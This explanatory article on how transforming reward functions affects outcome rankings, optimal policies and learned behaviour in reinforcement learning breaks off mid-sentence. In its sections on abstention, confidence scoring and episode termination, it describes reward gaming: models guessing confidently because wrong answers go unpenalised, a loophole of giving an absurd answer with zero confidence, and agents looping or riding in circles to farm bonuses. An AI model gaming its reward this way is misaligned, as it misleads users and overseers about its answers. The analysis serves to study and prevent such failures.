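# Which Changes to a Reward Preserve the Ranking of Outcomes, the Best Policy and What an AI System Learns

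## Outcomes, rewards and functions that preserve order

In reinforcement learning, a system does something and receives a numerical score, called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and the method is now a standard stage in making language models.

The people who set up the training choose the reward numbers and often change them, for example by multiplying everything by ten, capping the largest values, taking logarithms or subtracting an average. Many of these changes keep the outcomes in the same order, so whatever scored best before still scores best. For a single choice between outcomes that are certain, the best choice therefore stays the same. The trained system can still behave differently when outcomes depend on chance, when rewards are summed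 over time, or because of the details of a real training run.

### Rewards, returns and policies

A reward can be given for a whole outcome, an answer or a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. It usually assigns a probability to each available action in each situation.

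Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat that has a target of 70°F. It earns a reward of 1 for each step when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. By trial and error, it might learn the policy "heater on below 70, off otherwise". This policy is sensible but may not be the best. If the room keeps warming after the heater shuts off, switching it off slightly early could earn more reward.

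An optimal policy gets the highest possible value of the training objective, which is normally the expected return (the return averaged over random events). The learned policy is the policy that a finite training run produces, and it may not be optimal.

This set-up is usually simpler for language models. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer is one action, and a single reward comes at the end, usually without discounting.

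Many of the methods in use are policy gradients. The system samples an action, and the method computes the action's advantage, which is how much better it did than some baseline, such as the average reward. The update to the system's parameters is then

step size × advantage × ∇ log π(action),

where π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. A larger advantage makes a larger move. So the update depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

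### The order rule

Let f be a function that someone applies to every reward before training. It is strictly increasing if a larger input always gives a larger output. In that case, for any two rewards a and b,

f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b.

If a > b, then f(a) > f(b) by definition. Conversely, suppose that f(a) > f(b). If a equalled b, the outputs would be equal, and if a were smaller than b, f(a) would be smaller than f(b). Both contradict the supposition, so a > b.

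When a system chooses among several outcomes, each certain to follow if chosen, applying an increasing function to the reward doesn't change which outcome has the highest reward, because the function keeps higher rewards above lower ones. Tied outcomes stay tied, since equal inputs give equal outputs. The function need not be continuous, and it only has to increase over the values that the reward takes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) introduces the term "rank-preserving" for a reward that puts every pair of actions in the same order as another reward does.

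A strictly decreasing function gives a smaller output for a larger input, so it reverses the ranking of outcomes and makes the best outcome the worst. A stray minus sign in the training code is enough to do this. Applying a second strictly decreasing function restores the original order.

The rule also requires the same f for all the outcomes being compared. If an engineer subtracts 5 points from long answers only, the new score is no longer a function of the old reward, so the proof does not apply.

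### Where the rule stops applying

Several common operations preserve order only under certain conditions. Suppose a language model can give a poor, fair or good answer to a question, with rewards −2, 1 and 4.

Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. The three rewards become −1, 1 and 1. Clipping is only weakly increasing, which means it never puts a worse outcome above a better one but can make them equal. The good and fair answers now tie for best, so a system that maximises the clipped reward has no reason to prefer either. (Clipped rewards are common in the training of game-playing agents.) Rounding can also create ties, but only between rewards that are close together. Even a strictly increasing function can create ties when a computer evaluates it. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) has slightly different values at r = 40 and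 r = 50, but ordinary double-precision arithmetic returns exactly 1 for both.

Squaring preserves the ranking of outcomes if no reward is negative. This is because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), which has the same sign as a − b whenever a + b is positive, and two different non-negative rewards always have a positive sum. If any reward is negative, squaring can change the ranking. For example, if a poor, a fair and a good answer have rewards of −2, 1 and 4, the squares are 4, 1 and 16, so the poor answer now ranks above the fair one. The good answer still ranks first, but if the poor answer's reward were −5, its square would be 25 and it would rank first instead.

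The reciprocal reverses the order of two rewards with the same sign and keeps the order of two rewards with opposite signs, because 1/a − 1/b = (b − a)/(ab). It is undefined at zero. The three rewards −2, 1 and 4 become −0.5, 1 and 0.25. The poor answer stays at the bottom while the other two change places, so the reciprocal is neither increasing nor decreasing over the whole set. Someone who tests it only on positive rewards, sees a reversal and corrects it with a minus sign will get a wrong ranking the first time a negative reward appears.

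### Ordinal and cardinal scales

A ranking gives ordinal information, which is the order of outcomes from best to worst. Cardinal information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. The table shows eight scorings of the same three answers. Its last column gives the gap between good and fair divided by the gap between fair and poor, for scorings that keep the order or only create ties.

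| Scoring | Poor | Fair | Good | Order | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (original) | −2 | 1 | 4 | poor, fair, good | 1 |
| 10r + 50 | 30 | 60 | 90 | unchanged | 1 |
| r³ | −8 | 1 | 64 | unchanged | 7 |
| log(r + 3) | 0 | 1.39 | 1.95 | unchanged | 0.40 |
| clip to [−1, 1] | −1 | 1 | 1 | fair and good tie | 0 |
| r² | 4 | 1 | 16 | fair, poor, good | – |
| 1/r | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | poor, good, fair | – |
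| −r | 2 | −1 | −4 | reversed | – |

On the original scale, the step from fair to good is worth as much as the step from poor to fair. Cubing the scores makes it worth seven times as much, and taking their logarithm makes it worth less than half as much. All three scorings rank the answers in the same order.

Only 10r + 50 preserves both the order and the gap ratio. It is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive constant c and adds a constant d. The added constant cancels out of every gap, since (ca + d) − (cb + d) = c(a − b), and c then cancels out of every ratio of gaps. Conversely, any rescoring that preserves the order and all the gap ratios is a positive affine transformation. Two outcomes with different rewards determine c and d, and the ratios then require every other outcome's new reward to equal cr + d. Cardinal information is therefore exactly the information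 that positive affine transformations preserve.

Temperature works the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. A rise of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 10 on either scale. But it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

The gaps between rewards make no difference to a single choice between certain outcomes. They matter when the rewards of several outcomes are added or averaged, whether the outcomes come from chance or from different tasks. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two language models and three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. Model B therefore wins on more prompts, but Model A has the larger total improvement,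 100 to 0.4. A record of which answer won on each prompt gives no basis for deciding which method of comparison is right.

### Rewards with only two values

Many current rewards are binary. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a now standard way to improve reasoning in language models, a program checks each answer and, in the simplest form, gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. With only two possible rewards, there is no difference between ordinal and cardinal information.

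Suppose the reward takes only the values a and b, with a < b, and let f be any strictly increasing function. Define

c = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) and d = f(a) − ca.

The numerator and denominator of c are both positive, so c is positive. Substituting gives ca + d = f(a) and cb + d = f(b), so f equals the positive affine transformation cr + d on the only two values that occur. The graph of cr + d is the straight line through (a, f(a)) and (b, f(b)). For example, cubing rewards of −1 and 2 gives −1 and 8, and so does 3r + 2.

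The argument no longer works with three values, because the first two determine the line and the third may not fall on it. For example, squaring 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 1 and 4, but the line through the first two points would give 2 for the third.

Suppose a reward has only two values, a and the higher value b, and a policy gets b with probability p. Its expected reward is a + (b − a)p before a strictly increasing function f is applied to the reward, and f(a) + (f(b) − f(a))p afterwards. Both increase with p, so any strictly increasing function keeps policies in the same order by expected reward. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore avoid much of the trouble that these functions can cause with graded rewards.

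Rewards of 0 and 10 rank policies exactly as rewards of 0 and 1 do, but they make every advantage ten times as large. The protection of the ranking also covers only functions applied to the two-valued reward itself. The sum of two right-or-wrong checks can be 0, 1 or 2, and the thermostat's return, which adds up a two-valued reward over all the steps, can be any count of good steps. A curved function applied to those totals can change the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

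Two-valued rewards also give little information about outcomes, because all correct answers tie. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) includes a toy case with five possible answers, three of them correct. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that spreads its choices over all three in any proportion, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. This matters in practice because models trained on such rewards often lose variety. They become more likely to get a problem right in one attempt, but the share of problems they solve at least once in many attempts falls, sometimes below its level before training.

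### Three questions about a changed reward

A change to a reward can be harmless in three senses. It can preserve the ranking of outcomes, the optimal policy (or the whole set of optimal policies, where there are ties), or the policy learned in an actual run. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a reward transformation as a map from one reward function to another, and ask which transformations leave a given object, such as the set of optimal policies, unchanged. They call the object invariant to those transformations.

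A change to a reward can alter the ranking of outcomes without altering the optimal policy. Squaring rewards of −2, 1 and 4 gives 4, 1 and 16, which reverses the order of the two lowest outcomes, yet a system that picks one certain outcome should still pick the best one. When outcomes are uncertain, a change that preserves the ranking can still alter the optimal policy. In one common setting, where training also penalises departures from a starting model, preserving the ranking does guarantee something, though much less than keeping the same optimal policy. *On Symmetric Losses* proves that a reward with the right ranking is enough there for the optimal policy to do better than the starting model by the true reward.

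Rewards that share an optimal policy can produce very different learned policies after a single update. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and the rewards are 3 and 1. The average is 2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the policy stores one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, one exact gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to about 73%. If both rewards are multiplied by ten, the same step size raises it from 50% to 99.995%. Squaring the original rewards to 9 and 1 gives about 98%. All three cases have the same ranking and the same optimal policy, which always gives the better answer.

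Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, found the same split in methods for training language models on right-or-wrong rewards. They showed that several popular methods amount to maximising an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, averaged over questions. The function is the probability itself for the simplest policy gradient, and close to the logarithm for a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers. These functions act on the probability, not on the reward, so the two-value result does not make the methods equivalent. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly has the same optimum under either function, which is to put all the probability on correct answers.

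Training proceeds differently under each function. When the objective is the plain probability of success, a small increase in that probability counts equally on every question. Under the logarithm, the same increase counts fifty times as much on a question the model gets right 1% of the time as on one it gets right half the time. Davis and Recht say the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many questions, and they see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain probability.

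If training stops early, or the model cannot get everything right, the resulting policy will fall short of that shared optimum, and the order among imperfect policies starts to matter. Skalse and colleagues make the related point that, because practical algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just which ones are best.

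## Uncertain outcomes and expected reward

Suppose a system can take a sure reward of 4 or gamble on an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble has a mean reward of 5, so a system that maximises expected reward should gamble. If an engineer replaces every reward with its square root, the sure option gives 2 and the gamble has a mean of half of √10, about 1.58. The three outcomes are still in the same order, but the optimal policy is now to take the sure option.

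An average depends on the gaps between rewards. On the original scale, winning the gamble gains 6 over the sure option and losing it costs 4. After the square root, winning gains 1.16 and losing costs 2. Functions that flatten out, such as the square root and the logarithm, shrink the gaps at the top and so favour safe options. Functions that steepen favour gambles. Squaring the rewards, for instance, makes the same gamble beat even a sure 6, by 50 to 36. (A method that only counted how often one option beat the other would call the gamble and the sure 4 a tie.)

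A slight curve may not change the choice in a particular case. If the engineer raises rewards to a power a, the gamble still beats the sure 4 as long as a is above about 0.76. But a power of 0.9, which preserves that choice, reverses the choice between the same gamble and a sure 4.9.

An outcome can be uncertain even without a source of randomness such as dice or a noisy sensor. A factual question has a fixed answer, but a language model may not know it. If the model is right on 60% of the questions that look alike to it, answering one of them is a gamble with a 60% chance of success, and training averages the rewards over many such questions.

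### Which functions keep every gamble in order

Decision theorists call a gamble with known probabilities a lottery. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any two sets of numbers that represent the same preferences in this way differ only by a positive affine transformation.

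The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The utilities chosen for the best and worst options determine the utility of every option in between. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok has utility 4.

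In reinforcement learning the objective is already an expectation, so only the uniqueness part matters. One direction of its proof is immediate. The mean of cr + d is c times the mean of r, plus d, so replacing r with cr + d keeps all lotteries in the same order when c is positive.

For the other direction, let w and b be the worst and best rewards and m any reward in between. Define

p = (m − w) / (b − w).

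A lottery that pays b with probability p and w otherwise has a mean of exactly m, so it ties with a sure m. If a function f preserves every ranking of lotteries, including ties, then

f(m) = p f(b) + (1 − p) f(w).

This puts f(m) on the straight line through (w, f(w)) and (b, f(b)). The same argument works for every m, so f(r) = cr + d for every reward r, and c is positive because b must still rank above w. The proof also works without exact ties, because a lottery with a slightly higher chance of b beats a sure m and one with a slightly lower chance loses to it, which squeezes f(m) onto the same line.

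The probability p is a practical way to interpret a reward scale. With rewards of −2, 1 and 4 for a poor, fair and good answer, a sure fair answer has the same expected reward as a gamble with a 50% chance of a good answer and a poor one otherwise. Cubing the rewards lowers that probability to 12.5%, and taking log(r + 3) raises it to 71%. A system trained on the cubes should therefore choose the gamble in many cases where a system trained on the logarithms should choose the sure answer.

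### Lotteries that every increasing function ranks alike

Some pairs of lotteries keep their order under any increasing function of the reward. This happens when one lottery first-order stochastically dominates the other. Lottery A dominates lottery B in this way if, for every reward level x, A has at least as high a chance as B of giving x or more, and a higher chance for at least one x.

To see why this is enough, list the possible rewards in increasing order as r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. The expected value of f(r) is

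f(r₁) + Σ (f(rᵢ) − f(rᵢ₋₁)) × P(reward ≥ rᵢ), summed from i = 2 to n.

The expected value of a lottery is f(r₁) plus the sum of the further steps, each multiplied by the probability of getting that far. If f is strictly increasing, every step is positive. A is at least as likely as B to reach each step, and more likely to reach at least one, so A has the higher expected value whatever the sizes of the steps.

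If neither A nor B dominates the other, which one has the higher expected reward depends on the sizes of the steps in the reward function. If B is more likely than A to reach some level x, a function with one huge step at x and tiny steps elsewhere gives B the higher expected reward. The table gives three policies that produce poor, fair and good answers with different probabilities.

| Policy | Poor / fair / good | Mean of r | Mean of r³ | Mean of log(r + 3) |
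|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% / 30% / 45% | 1.60 | 27.1 | 1.29 |
| B | 35% / 35% / 30% | 0.85 | 16.8 | 1.07 |
| C | 0% / 100% / 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.39 |

Policy A dominates policy B because it is more likely to give at least a fair answer (75% to 65%) and more likely to give a good one (45% to 30%), so it ranks above B in every column. Policy C always gives a fair answer, which makes it less likely than A or B to give a bad answer but also less likely to give a good one. It therefore neither dominates nor is dominated by either policy, and it ranks second on the original scale, last on the cubes and first on the logarithms.

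Dominance also explains why right-or-wrong rewards are safe: the policy that is right more often always dominates.

### When to answer and when to abstain

A third outcome removes that protection, and language models have an obvious one, which is to say "I don't know". Score a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, where k is positive. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of p − k(1 − p). This is above zero when

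p > k / (1 + k).

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All three scoring rules rank a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but a model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two and abstain under the third.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold falls to zero and abstaining scores the same as being wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They prove that when a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Their opening example asks for Kalai's birthday, but only if the model knows it. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. A blind guess has about a 1 in 365 chance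 of being right, so under this grading it has a higher expected score than abstaining. Any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer would make abstaining better than such a guess.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer that contains falsehoods. Benchmarks need not be training rewards, but developers want high scores on them, and the usual training reward for correct answers also marks them right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

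Their remedy is to state the threshold t in each question's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is the formula above solved for k. (The September 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Some school exams already deduct marks for wrong answers and tell candidates so. Stating the threshold matters because no single level of caution is best for every penalty. A model given the threshold can adjust its caution, so one model could be best under every penalty.

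### Training with three-valued rewards

The points above concern the optimal policy. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models learn by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, the models were also trained with a binary reward, which gave −1 for abstentions as well. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

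With access to retrieved documents, the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 48.8% of the CRAG test questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly before training. Training with the binary reward raised correct answers to 60.3% but left 39.5% wrong, so it almost never abstained. With the three-valued reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 24%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

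That comparison changes the order of outcomes as well as the gaps, because the binary reward makes abstaining tie with being wrong. A smaller experiment in the same study isolates the gaps. Wei and colleagues kept +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and set the reward for abstaining to −0.5, 0 or +0.5, all of which preserve the order. In general, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds

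(abstain − wrong) / (right − wrong),

where each word stands for that outcome's reward. The three settings therefore have thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Abstained | Wrong | Right | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% | 76% |

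As abstaining became more valuable, the model answered less often and was right more often when it did answer, as expected from the thresholds. But it probably didn't follow the thresholds closely. A model that answered only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right should usually be right on well over 75% of the questions it answers, and this one was right on 76%. The thresholds are also only a guide here, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

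Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining, which gave the best result on their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That measure also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours the model trained with 0. If abstentions count +0.5, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points to 49.2. If they count −0.5, however, the model trained with 0 gets 25.2 points and the model trained with −0.5 only 23.1. This last difference is small and may be chance, but training on a reward doesn't guarantee the best policy for that reward.

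### Scoring stated confidence

A threshold builds one attitude to risk into the model. If the model instead states an accurate probability that its answer is right, each user can decide how much certainty to require. Training a model to do this requires a reward for the stated probability, and the choice between two rewards that rank outcomes in the same order matters unusually much here.

Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the forecast probability. One possible reward is −(q − y)², the negative of the Brier score. Another is −|q − y|. Each is a strictly increasing function of the other, so once the outcome is known, both rank forecasts the same way, with those closer to y ranked higher.

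They disagree about what to forecast. If the true probability is p, the expected value of the first reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the best forecast is q = p, the true probability. The expected value of the second reward is

−p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = −p + (2p − 1)q.

The expected absolute reward is a straight line in the forecast q, so the best forecast is 1 if the event's probability p is above one half and 0 if p is below. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 0.7 gets −0.21 on average under the squared reward, and a forecast of 1 gets −0.30. Under the absolute reward, the honest forecast gets −0.42 on average and the forecast of 1 gets −0.30.

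Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The squared reward is strictly proper. Taking the square root of the error preserves the order of every forecast and outcome, but the resulting reward is no longer strictly proper.

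A language model has an extra option that a weather forecaster lacks, because it chooses the answer as well as the confidence. If the squared reward were the whole reward, the model could give a deliberately absurd answer, state zero confidence and collect the maximum reward of 0. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding a point for correctness. With y = 1 for a right answer, their reward is

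y − (q − y)².

The added y doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so q = p is still best for any given answer. Setting q = p gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

Some strictly proper rules fail in this role. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, has no lower limit. If it replaces the squared term, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward even with honest confidence, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold, but never to zero. The problem arises only because the model can choose what it makes a forecast about. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trains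 a model to assign probabilities to a fixed list of options, and adding the logarithmic and squared penalties is safe there because both are smallest at the target probabilities.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared their reward with the ordinary reward for correctness alone. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

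Training with the ordinary reward gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions that neither model had trained on, the untrained base model had a calibration error of 0.40. Ordinary training raised it to 0.46, and the new reward lowered it to 0.21. That error is still large, and the model trained with the new reward sometimes stated high confidence in answers that contradicted one another.

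Most of the improvement came from the new reward, although the method also prompted the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The same prompt lowered the ordinary model's error on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained on the new reward had an error of 0.09 without that reasoning. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well as the new method on the original task, with an error of 0.07, but less well on the other six (0.24), and it requires running two models. None of these experiments compares the squared reward with the absolute one. The ordinary reward ignored stated confidence, so the prediction that an absolute reward would push forecasts to 0 or 1 rests on the derivation.

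## Rewards that add up over time

Rewards that add up over several steps raise the same problem as chance, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, each with two steps. The first route gives rewards of 3 and 3, and the second gives 5 and 0, so the first has the higher return, 6 to 5. If an engineer squares the reward at every step, the individual rewards stay in the same order because none is negative. But the first route's return becomes 9 + 9 = 18 and the second's becomes 25 + 0 = 25, so the second route is now the best.

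The ranking of totals, like that of averages, depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. The second route originally gains 2 over the first on the opening step and loses 3 on the next, so it ranks lower. After squaring, it gains 16 and loses 9, so it ranks higher. Functions that get steeper as rewards grow favour routes with a few large rewards, and functions that get flatter favour routes that spread their reward evenly. For example, taking square roots puts a route with rewards of 2 and 2 ahead of one with rewards of 5 and 0, by 2.83 to 2.24.

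### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually model tasks with several steps as Markov decision processes. At each step the system is in some state s and chooses an action a. It then moves to the next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′).

The value of a state is the expected return from there onwards. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action first. If the system acts optimally afterwards, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

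Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions a′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation. In each state, the optimal actions are those with the highest Q-value.

An episode ends when the system enters a terminal state. In the formal model, the system then stays there forever and receives a reward of 0 at every step.

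### Multiplying by a constant and adding one

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every return by c, so it keeps all policies in the same order by expected return. An exercise in Stanford University's *CS234* (2022) uses this to rescale rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum M, no return can exceed M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ). Multiplying the rewards by (1 − γ)/M therefore puts every value between 0 and 1 without changing the optimal policy.

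Adding c to the reward at every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … to the return. This sum is c/(1 − γ) in a discounted task that never ends, and cT in an undiscounted task with a fixed length of T steps. In both cases, every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change the order of policies if the policy affects how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent can earn a total of 5 and finish after one step, or earn a total of 6 and finish after four, with no discounting. The longer route is better. Adding −1 to every step leaves 4 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so the short route becomes better. In general, the totals become 5 + c and 6 + 4c, so the short route is better whenever c is below −1/3.

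*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) states that the shift is safe if, from any given state, all possible paths have the same length. In the paper's example of what goes wrong otherwise, an agent in a grid world loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the −1 becomes +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

The failure comes from the zero rewards after an episode ends. An engineer who adds −1 to "every step" doesn't change those zeros, so the same function isn't applied to all the rewards. If the zeros also became −1, both routes in a discounted task would lose exactly 1/(1 − γ), and their order would stay the same.

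Some papers state the rule without the condition. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes the lemma "The optimal policy is invariant to affine transformations in the reward function." The proof is that adding a constant to the reward in the Bellman equation shifts all the Q-values equally. This is right for an endless discounted task, but when a task can end, the terminal state keeps its value of 0 while the other values shift.

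Ordinary utility theory does allow an added constant, because there the constant applies once to a whole outcome. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied the case where outcomes are histories of any length. They assumed the usual conditions on preferences between lotteries, and also that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed discount for that step. Preferences that meet all these conditions correspond to a reward for each step, which is unique up to a positive scale factor. No constant can be added, because the utility of an empty history is fixed at 0. A step's reward is positive if a history of that step alone is better than an empty one, negative if worse, and 0 if equally good. Skalse and colleagues found a similar limit. If a change to the reward keeps all stretches of behaviour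 in the same order by return, whatever their length, it must be increasing and must map 0 to 0 (ignoring steps that can never occur).

The condition on length also applies to two-valued rewards. Any strictly increasing function of such a reward equals cr + d on the two values that occur, so it is safe to apply at every step if all episodes have the same length. But if the policy can end the episode early, rewards of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one give the agent a reason to continue, while rewards of 0 and −1 give it a reason to stop, even though both rank the steps the same way.

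Rewards that engineers learn from human comparisons are especially prone to this problem, because the comparisons often don't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) recommends treating each episode as if it continued forever with zero reward after it ends, so that the comparisons also determine the value of ending.

### Survival and termination in imitation learning

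The same fault appeared in adversarial imitation learning, a popular family of methods for copying an expert. The system has recordings of the expert's behaviour but no access to the expert's reward. For each step, a second network, called the discriminator, estimates D, the probability that the step came from the expert and not from the system. The system's reward is an increasing function of D, and three such functions are common.

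| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rank single steps identically. But −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive, while the end of an episode counts as 0. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the system therefore gains by prolonging an episode under the first reward and by ending it under the second, whatever the expert did.

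Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps on both routes, so the discriminator that best separates the two policies gives it an output, D, of 1/2. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the loop's, so D is 2/3. The expert never takes the step back from 2 to 1, so D is 0 there.

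With the reward −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the loop has 2.44. The expert's route wins only when γ is below about 0.73, far lower than the values in normal use. (The paper prints the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are logarithms to base 10. The comparison comes out the same in any base.)

The reward log D fails on the opposite sort of task. Suppose the expert keeps a walking robot upright, and the system imitates it so well that D is 0.5 at every step. Each step then gives a reward of −0.69. If the robot falls and the discriminator immediately outputs D = 0.01, the reward for that step is −4.6 and the episode ends. After seven steps, perfect imitation has a lower total reward than falling on the first step.

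Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much a robot can learn from the sign of the reward alone. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay up, they used an untrained discriminator that output D = 0.5 for every input. The reward −log(1 − D) was then a constant 0.69 per step and contained no information about the expert. The robot still learned to score around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than a method that learned directly from the expert's recorded actions. Good results on tasks like this are therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

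On two tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the same reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues then had the discriminator score the terminal state too, so that ending an episode had a learned reward instead of an automatic 0. With that change, the arm quickly learned both tasks.

The third function in the table can take either sign, but the problem remains. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the system's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and the system learns to finish early. The learned terminal reward is also limited, because it gives every ending the same reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a task may have several ways to end, only some of which count as success.

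### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often add rewards for progress when the main reward comes too rarely to learn from. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote an experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

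In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back therefore give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them for ever. If the step back also loses an extra 3, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds

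F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent collects the potential on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over the first n steps of any path, the additions to the return are

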